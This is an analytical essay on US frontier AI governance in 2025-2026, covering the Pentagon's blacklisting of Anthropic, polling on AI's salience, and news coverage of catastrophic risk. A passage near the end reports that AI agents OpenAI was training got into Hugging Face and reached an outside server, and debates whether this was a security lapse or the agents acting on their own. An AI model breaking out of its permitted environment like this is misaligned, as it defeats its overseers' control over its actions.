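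American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

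On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Biden had used the same law to make labs report their safety tests. The presidential power survived the change of government, but Hegseth wanted to use it to remove a lab's limits.

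Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Agencies began complying the same day. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the formal designation followed in early March and was the first applied to an American company.

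The government did not behave as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, told Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the rulings conflict. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She struck down one designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, though she left the department free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2-1 and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Defense News'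 *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

Much of the industry took Anthropic's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from several technology trade groups, including TechNet, and from employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. OpenAI as a company, however, announced its own deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater".

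When a policy monopoly punishes one of its members, the other members would normally have some say. But the president and the defence secretary punished Anthropic against the wishes of the industry's trade groups. Anthropic then had to seek help from the courts, which neither it nor the White House controlled. The appeals court that ruled against Anthropic had also ruled against the AEC in the 1971 Calvert Cliffs case, which outsiders to nuclear policy had brought. In 2026 one of the largest labs was in the same position as those outsiders.

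The dispute shows how little protection an individual lab had. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 without the injunction, and the June export controls then temporarily took its newest models off the market. If the labs' core interest is to decide what their models are for and when to sell them, one of the three or four most important labs lost on both counts within five months. The labs' shared interests may still have been safe, since Trump never demanded a licence from all of them and OpenAI gained a customer.

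### Presidential control, within limits

Wallsten offered another explanation in March 2026. He argued that the administration was already governing AI development through export controls, purchasing and changes to the testing centre, but that different officials had made each decision under different pressures, with no strategy connecting them. The situation he describes sounds more like a field that has not yet formed into a subsystem than one that anyone controls.

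His description suits the first year of Trump's term. It suits the rest of 2026 less well, because Trump or his closest aides made the main decisions from June onwards, and in October he put the issue under a group that answers to him. These decisions were often inconsistent. The White House ignored frontier testing in March and ordered it in June, and Amodei signed Trump's accord four days after the appeals court upheld the blacklisting of Amodei's company. Such inconsistency is compatible with presidential control, which requires only that the president can change course and the others cannot stop him.

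By that standard, the record clearly fits presidential control better than a monopoly. The federal duties on labs ended when one president left office, and his successor created new arrangements, chose who took part and punished a company that refused his terms. The labs remained free of licensing requirements under both presidents, but that would probably have been true under any president who couldn't get a law through Congress.

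Trump's control has not extended to the states, which kept passing laws after his December order, and the courts have only partly accepted that control. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A win for Anthropic would remove the remaining supply chain designation, but the government could still choose other suppliers and use export controls.

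## What opinion polls show about public involvement

Voters could also limit what the president and the labs do if enough of them cared about AI when they voted. Most polls on AI cover other questions, such as whether people like the technology or want more rules for it, rather than how much AI affects their vote.

Pollsters can measure which policy people prefer, how strongly they feel about it (intensity), and whether it affects how they vote (salience). A politician can ignore a preference if nobody acts on it. Suppose 70 percent of voters want stricter rules for AI but choose candidates based on grocery prices. A senator could then block those rules without losing votes, and a closed circle could keep governing AI.

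Intensity and salience are more dangerous to insiders. People with strong feelings go to hearings, file lawsuits and give money, and a few of them can be enough to have an effect. Dan Ford didn't need a majority behind him to seek a hearing on the Plymouth reactor. When an issue becomes salient, politicians have a reason to take it away from whoever has been handling it quietly.

### Concern rose sharply once, in 2023

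Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37 percent were more concerned in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022. The share rose to 52 percent in 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. In the latest survey, which reached 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, only 9 percent were more excited than concerned (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026).

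Answers to a question that Gallup asks with Bentley University have changed more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. The overall share was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, but among people under 30 it rose from 30 percent to 47 percent.

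In the same survey, only 27 percent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier but a little above the 2023 level. Republicans trusted businesses most, at 35 percent, down from 41 percent. The question covers every business that uses AI, so it is only a rough guide to what people think of the labs.

Support for regulation is broad. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked largely the same people about government regulation of AI twice in 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report*, 2026). In February and March, 65 percent of 1,330 adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, 68 percent of 1,320 said so, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Only 8 percent said it had done too much. In the summer poll, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans answered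 "too little".

The parties were also 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results of an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four percent of all respondents said development was too fast, as did 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

Many people don't trust politicians on AI either. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. In July, Pew asked people which party they agreed with on twelve policy areas (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). On AI, 51 percent said neither, the largest share for any area. The budget deficit came next, at 33 percent.

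Unlike the nuclear insiders of the 1950s, AI's insiders do not have favourable polls. Any favourable policy image they can rely on exists among officials and specialists rather than the public.

### Hardly anyone names AI as a top problem

Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, "advancement of computers/technology" never rose above 1 percent between March and September 2026. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership and 31 percent named an economic problem.

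Other pollsters have used different methods. AP-NORC (2025) let people list up to five problems they wanted the government to work on. Echelon Insights gave voters a list of 16 issues in its June survey (2026), and Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked voters in competitive districts what Congress should make its top priority. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) asked which issue people most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about.

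| Poll | Dates | People asked | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 4–8 December 2025 | 1,146 adults | 3%, including technology and social media |
| Navigator Research | 5–14 May 2026 | 1,500 likely voters | 1% |
| Echelon Insights | June 2026 | Voters nationally | 1% as the biggest issue, 4% as first or second |
| Pew Research Center | 6–12 July 2026 | 1,793 adults | 2%, including other technology |
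| Gallup | September 2026 | Adults | 1%, for computers and technology generally |

These figures may understate AI's importance. Someone who fears losing a job to AI might answer "unemployment", and someone angry about a data centre might answer "the cost of living". But only 1 percent named unemployment in Gallup's September poll, so that category can't include many people worried about AI.

Congressional staff seem to have judged public opinion the same way. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Six percent included AI or data centres, and 93 percent included inflation. Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities just before the election.

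### How a question changes its answer

In an experiment within its July survey, Pew also asked all respondents the same question about what candidates should discuss. Half answered in their own words, and the other half chose from a short list.

| Answer | Own words (1,793 people) | From a list (1,761 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 27% | 47% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
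| Technology or AI | 2% | Not on the list |
| No answer or not sure | 27% | 2% |

The share of people who chose healthcare was nearly five times as high when Pew showed them a list that included it. Many of those who chose it probably had no particular issue in mind until Pew suggested some. AI wasn't on the list, and too few people wrote it in for it to appear in Pew's breakdown of other answers.

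*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77 percent of registered voters in a May Fox News poll thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. A month later, only 4 percent of voters in Echelon's poll put AI among the country's two biggest issues. Both results can be right, because people may sincerely think AI regulation is urgent when asked about it but rarely think about it otherwise.

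Groups that campaign on AI also publish polls, and these need more caution. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Few people would object to waiting for proof of safety, and a question that also mentioned China catching up might have drawn less support. *National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 70 percent of 2,257 likely voters, including 58 percent of Republicans, did not trust AI companies to give safety enough priority.

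A September 2025 poll is more persuasive because its question included a tradeoff. Gallup conducted it with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Eighty percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, according to a memo by Public Citizen (2026). Public Citizen wants stricter rules and chose which polls to cite, but the think tank had no obvious reason to tilt the question toward support for rules.

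### Public preferences and federal policy

On several points, federal policy is a long way from what most people tell pollsters they want.

| Preference | Support | Federal policy in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More regulation of AI | 68% say the government has done too little (Annenberg) | Congress has passed no broad AI law |
| Safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% (Gallup, in Public Citizen's memo) | Trump ended the labs' duty to report safety tests and put no binding duty in its place |
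| Safety tests by independent experts | 72% (the same poll) | The labs have promised outside audits, but no federal law requires them |
| Washington to lead on regulation | 52%, against 15% for the states (Annenberg) | California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, and Congress has none |

Congress often fails to do what most people want, even on subjects that get constant attention. For example, large majorities have supported background checks for all gun buyers for years, but Congress has never required them for every private sale. A gap between public opinion and AI policy is therefore not enough to show that insiders are defying the public.

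Divided government explains part of the gap, since Republicans controlled the House in 2023 and 2024 while Democrats controlled the Senate. It can't explain 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held both chambers and the White House, though most bills still needed 60 votes in the Senate.

People who agree that the government has done too little may still want different laws. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on environmental harm. A third of Annenberg's respondents couldn't say whether Washington or the states should lead. A legislator could learn from these polls that people want more regulation, but not much about what to put in a bill.

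Low salience is probably the most important explanation, but it doesn't settle whether there is a monopoly, because a monopoly would also benefit from it. Evidence for a monopoly would have to include signs that insiders had kept the public from paying attention. Recent events suggest otherwise. Ortutay and Sanders note that in 2026 even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage. If those leaders meant it, the president refused a slowdown that some of the most powerful insiders and most of the public wanted, which fits presidential control better than a monopoly.

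### Jobs and data centres, or catastrophe?

The long-running Pew and Gallup questions don't cover catastrophic risk, so they can't show whether fear of it has grown. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life over the next ten years, but loss of control over AI wasn't one of them. People most often expected harm to privacy (69 percent), followed by children's safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent). On household utility costs, 38 percent expected harm and 26 percent weren't sure.

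In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so about protecting workers. Respondents could rate both as important, so these answers don't show which fear is stronger. When voters have to choose between economic disruption and AI escaping human control, they lean toward economic disruption as the bigger worry, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. The foundation is a policy group with its own views on AI, but its finding fits the other evidence. Many people probably hold both fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own, and he also mentioned *The Terminator*.

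The share of U.S. workers who worry that technology could make their own jobs obsolete rose by seven percentage points in a year, to 27 percent, as Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*.

Data centres provoke some of the strongest feelings. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Jones (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data centre nearby, and 48 percent oppose it strongly. Annenberg found that opposition to new local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent between two surveys about four months apart, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 percent. Of the opinions Annenberg measured in both surveys, only this one clearly changed.

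Congress could respond to most of these complaints by making data centres pay more for electricity, restricting children's use of chatbots and paying for retraining. The labs would still decide when a frontier model was safe to release. The public would then be involved in a noisy argument about AI's effects on daily life, while specialists continued to handle the most powerful models among themselves.

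Some critics of nuclear power first objected to the hot water plants released into rivers, rather than to reactor safety. Data centres could likewise draw people into AI policy, though less directly. Anyone who objected to a nuclear plant could challenge its licence at the AEC, the agency that also set the safety rules, but a county board that rejects a data centre has no say over the models a lab trains elsewhere.

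## News coverage of catastrophic risk since 2023

News coverage of catastrophic risk, the danger that AI helps to kill large numbers of people or escapes human control, is much less steady than local coverage of a planned data centre, which can last for months. It surged in 2023 and again in 2026, with a long lull in between. The lull could help insiders, who keep working on the issue after reporters stop covering it, while a surge could hurt them by bringing in people they would rather keep out.

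### Two theories of a burst of attention

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that public interest in a problem tends to pass through five stages. He called this the issue-attention cycle and used pollution as his example.

1. Pre-problem. The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed it.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events wake the public, which expects a fairly quick solution.
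3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would take money and sacrifice, sometimes from groups that benefit from the problem.
4. Gradual decline of interest. People become discouraged, frightened or bored, and a newer issue takes over.
5. Post-problem. The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

If AI follows this cycle, an insider who dislikes a proposed rule may only have to wait. Baumgartner and Jones replied in their 1993 book that governments often create agencies and programmes while the public is excited, and that these shape policy long afterwards. They also distinguished bursts of enthusiasm, such as the one for nuclear power after the Second World War, from bursts of criticism, such as the one around 1970. Enthusiasm tends to produce institutions that suit the people already involved, while criticism brings in opponents who can break up a monopoly.

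The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Downs also thought that a problem usually gets more attention after the cycle than before it. Peters and Hogwood quote him on this in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), and test the idea on 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare the years before and after a peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher afterwards.

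Peters and Hogwood counted organisations, and they accept that officials can rearrange agencies without changing policy. But their scheme is useful for classifying what happens to the things a burst of attention produces. A government can keep a new body, replace it with another that deals with similar problems, or abolish it. By this scheme, Congress replaced the AEC in 1974, and Trump abolished Biden's reporting rule in 2025.

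### Counting the stories

The large counts of AI news do not separate stories about catastrophe from other stories. The EU's Joint Research Centre (2025) counted 293,729 articles in mainstream European media between January 2022 and July 2025, but they cover generative AI as a whole. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) is limited to risks and found 12,385 articles in six countries, but its search terms include driverless cars, facial recognition and virtual reality.

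The best available count comes from *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026). It covers 1,116,091 articles from November 2022 to June 2026, taken from GDELT, a database that indexes online news around the world. Each article contained one of 34 terms for generative AI and some sign that it concerned policy. The study tracked six themes. An article counted towards a theme if it used words from that theme's dictionary and a second program, which compares meanings, also matched it to the theme.

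One theme, "risk and safety", includes fears for human survival but also more ordinary harms and threats. Couaran and colleagues publish a monthly score for this theme but don't state the unit, so the scores are useful only for comparing one period with another. The table shows average scores, with each month weighted equally.

| Period | Main events | Average risk score |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2023 | Open letters on a pause and on extinction | 0.38 |
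| June–September 2023 | White House commitments; first Senate forum | 0.40 |
| October 2023–January 2024 | Biden's order; UK summit | 1.26 |
| February–October 2024 | Dispute over California's SB 1047 | 0.66 |
| November 2024–June 2026 | Trump's election and return; first state laws on frontier AI | 0.36 |

Spring 2023 scores surprisingly low. That March the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a pause. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both made headlines around the world.

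The method may explain the low score. Coverage of all aspects of AI was growing quickly at the time. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares the six months before the chatbot's launch with the six months after, and only about 1 percent of its Fox News articles date from before the launch. If the risk scores are averages per article, rapid growth in other AI stories would hide an increase in stories about extinction. The filter would also have removed any article about extinction that did not mention policy.

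The autumn peak is much clearer. The score quadrupled between September and October 2023, as Biden prepared his order and Britain prepared to host the first international AI safety summit on 1 and 2 November. But the score was nearly as high in January 2024 without an event of that kind, possibly because the theme also includes more ordinary harms.

The decline took about a year. In May 2024, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, by the critics Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, still described a "banner year" for AI panics. By December, Techdirt's *2024* reported that the panic had peaked and fallen. It attributed the fall to campaigners going too far, and cited the EU's AI Act and SB 1047 as cautionary tales. This resembles Downs's third stage, in which people realize what they would have to give up for a solution, though Techdirt was hostile to the campaigners from the start.

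The timing also suggests a simpler cause, competition from election news. The risk score fell from 0.91 in October 2024 to 0.30 in November, the month Trump won the presidency. Nisbet's (2006) model of how issues rise and fall in the press includes competition from other news and the kind of institution where the debate takes place. The kind of institution may have mattered over the following year, since a closed test at a government institute gives reporters little to write about.

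Interest in AI policy generally also faded. Between the autumn 2023 peak and the first half of 2026, the score for regulation fell by about half, while the score for risk fell by about three-quarters. Public concern, however, rose in 2023 and has stayed near that level in Pew's polls, so Downs's fourth stage fits the press better than the public.

Other studies find that news coverage of AI has become steady. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* examined 141,509 articles from the two years after ChatGPT's launch and found that an early focus on novelty gave way to stable coverage of subjects such as education and work. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) found that AI risk has been a persistent topic in the *Wall Street Journal* since 2016. That study covers risks that matter to investors, so it provides little evidence about coverage of extinction,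 but it suggests that AI no longer drops out of the news between peaks.

### Whose voices reporters use

A policy monopoly benefits when reporters treat its members as the natural authorities. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67 percent of the people quoted in *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. The rest came from government, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere. Industry supplied a smaller share, 27 percent, of the witnesses at congressional AI hearings in 2023 and 2024.

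Barakat also noticed that the paper usually called people from companies simply "experts", while one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". It tended to present academics and campaigners as sceptics, whatever they had said.

Her sample covers one newspaper for three months, and she does not say how many articles it contains. "Commercial technology" also includes far more than the labs; one of her examples is a story about a lawsuit that Elon Musk's social network X brought against researchers. A business reporter writing about a product launch will naturally quote the company that made it, so the figure can't show who dominates stories about catastrophic risk.

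*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that academics wrote many of the Swedish articles about long-term risk, while politicians and non-profit staff wrote none. These academics were mostly mathematicians, economists and philosophers. Computer scientists wrote more articles overall than academics from any other discipline, but none about long-term risk. The study concludes that an "academic elite" owned the issue, which is consistent with a small circle of specialists, though not one that the labs employ.

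The tone of AI reporting has been more favourable than the alarm of 2023 might suggest. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies that found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them. In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) studied 208 articles from three leading American dailies in the year before generative AI took off. They write that the news media are important monitors of technology hype but can also add to it.

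*Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that more recent coverage by two of those dailies, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, dealt mostly with generative AI's effects on society and the economy. Fear of catastrophe also appears in comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, which a study described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found in all three newspapers it examined. None of these studies tracks the tone of catastrophic-risk stories from 2023 to 2026, so they don't show how much it has changed.

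### The return of the subject in 2026

The GDELT count ends in June 2026, just before the subject returned to the front pages. In late July, OpenAI announced that AI agents it was training had got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. AI companies made more disclosures over the next three months, and Ortutay (2026) collected them for the Associated Press in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*.

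In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, supported him publicly and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

No published count covers these months, but there is good evidence that television took up the story. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a column, quotes the opening of NBC's morning show on 14 September ("Doomsday warning!") and of ABC's evening news the next day. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, Bonilla (2026), writing for a conservative media-monitoring group, called AI the "consensus top story" of the evening news. Both writers were attacking the networks, so they may have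 picked the most excitable moments, but they had no need to invent the lead stories.

Axios describes millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction. The heads of three labs had signed a public statement about extinction more than three years earlier, and Elon Musk and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had given their own estimates. If so many people discovered this only in 2026, that suggests the first burst of coverage left little impression. The public seems to have partly returned to Downs's first stage, in which experts are worried and hardly anyone else has noticed.

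Critics disagreed about whether the alarm served the AI industry. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, argued that the technology industry had persuaded reporters to repeat its exaggerations. Bonilla accused the press of campaigning for regulatory capture. In *Fox News*, the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026) reviewed 20 hours of the network's programmes and concluded that Fox, which played down the alarm, had spent the week defending the AI industry.

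How the Hugging Face incident is described affects who is needed to respond to it. In October, Higgins (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, which had followed a logical route to an outside server. On that reading, OpenAI had a security failure of the kind ordinary regulators know how to deal with. If the agents were instead acting on a will of their own, the government would need help from the few specialists who study such behaviour, many of whom work at the labs.

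### What each peak left behind

The table lists the main results of each period of attention. Most had other causes besides the coverage, and officials had started work on some of them before it began.

| Peak | What followed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023, open letters | No pause; voluntary White House commitments; nine Senate forums | No agency ever enforced the commitments, and the forums produced a roadmap that bound nobody |
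| Autumn 2023, Biden's order and the UK summit | UK AISI | Kept, with funding planned to 2030 |
| | The US testing centre, now CAISSI | Kept, with two new names and less independence |
| | The labs' duty to report safety tests | Abolished in January 2025 |
| August–October 2024, SB 1047 | A veto, then an expert group | Replaced by a narrower law, SB 53 |
| July–October 2026, Hugging Face and the extinction warnings | Trump's accord with the labs; the Super Intelligence Force; outside evaluators inside two labs | All in place, but only months old |
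| | Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence; a Senate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models | Neither is law |

Baumgartner and Jones are right that attention can create institutions that outlast it. The two safety institutes have outlasted the coverage that surrounded their founding, and UK AISI is now far larger than passing interest would explain. Downs's account fits better for binding duties on the labs. The only such duty to come from a peak in federal attention was the reporting rule, which is no longer in force.

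The strongest American laws on frontier AI don't fit either theory well, because legislators finished them when the press was paying little attention. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, when the GDELT risk score was 0.32. The score was 0.24 when Hochul signed New York's law that December, and 0.31 when the Illinois legislature passed its bill the following May. In the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, it had been 0.64, twice the September 2025 score. GDELT covers the whole world, so a local debate in Sacramento or Albany may barely register, but these laws clearly did not need international alarm to pass.

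President Trump's order on testing before release also came in a month with little news coverage of catastrophic risk. The score for June 2026 was 0.25, one of the lowest in the series. Officials had worried that spring about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in a cyberattack, and they seem to have acted on what they knew rather than on what was in the newspapers.

### Does the coverage protect insiders?

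It is reasonable to argue that a closed circle of labs, specialists and regulators governs frontier AI. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes a European politician who repeated the warning about extinction in 2023, praised the companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and worked to weaken the AI Act within months. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions, doubts that executives planned this and thinks they more likely saw the power of the story and used it.

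The two testing institutes are evidence for part of this argument. Baumgartner and Jones would expect fear to bring in opponents, as it did with nuclear reactors around 1970. In 2023, fear instead led governments to set up the institutes, which hire from the labs and need their permission to see a new model. This was probably because many of the people raising the alarm ran the labs or worked closely with them, so governments turned to those people for help. Much the same happened in September 2026, when the labs' leaders asked for a slowdown and then signed an accord to police themselves.

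People also kept moving between the labs and government during the alarm. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety at CAISSI in July, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September, the day Axios published its story. He said he shared the fear that people could permanently lose control of AI. His appointment may affect OpenAI's decisions for longer than any of that week's headlines, but few people watching the news would have heard of it.

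But outsiders also keep working when news coverage falls. Scott Wiener introduced a second bill after the veto, and the safety groups have paid staff and wealthy donors. The drop in coverage did set them back, since the later laws were weaker than the bills that had failed. Even so, labs that had no binding duties under state law when coverage peaked in 2023 now have them in California, with New York and Illinois to follow.

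Repeated alarms also damage the favourable image that a monopoly needs. Nuclear insiders in the 1950s could present reactor safety as a matter for experts because the experts sounded confident. Anthropic can't easily do that when the head of one of its safety teams says AI might kill everyone. In September, Trump tried to restore that image by calling the warnings a "hoax" and saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

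On balance, volatile attention has protected the labs' freedom to release models more than it has protected anyone's control over policy. The surges in attention neither broke up a monopoly nor left a stable group in charge. Each time, the politician in office chose the response: Biden issued an order, Newsom used his veto, and Trump called the labs' leaders to lunch. During the last lull, a new president cancelled the 2023 reporting rule, and the arrangements of 2026 have not yet been through a lull.
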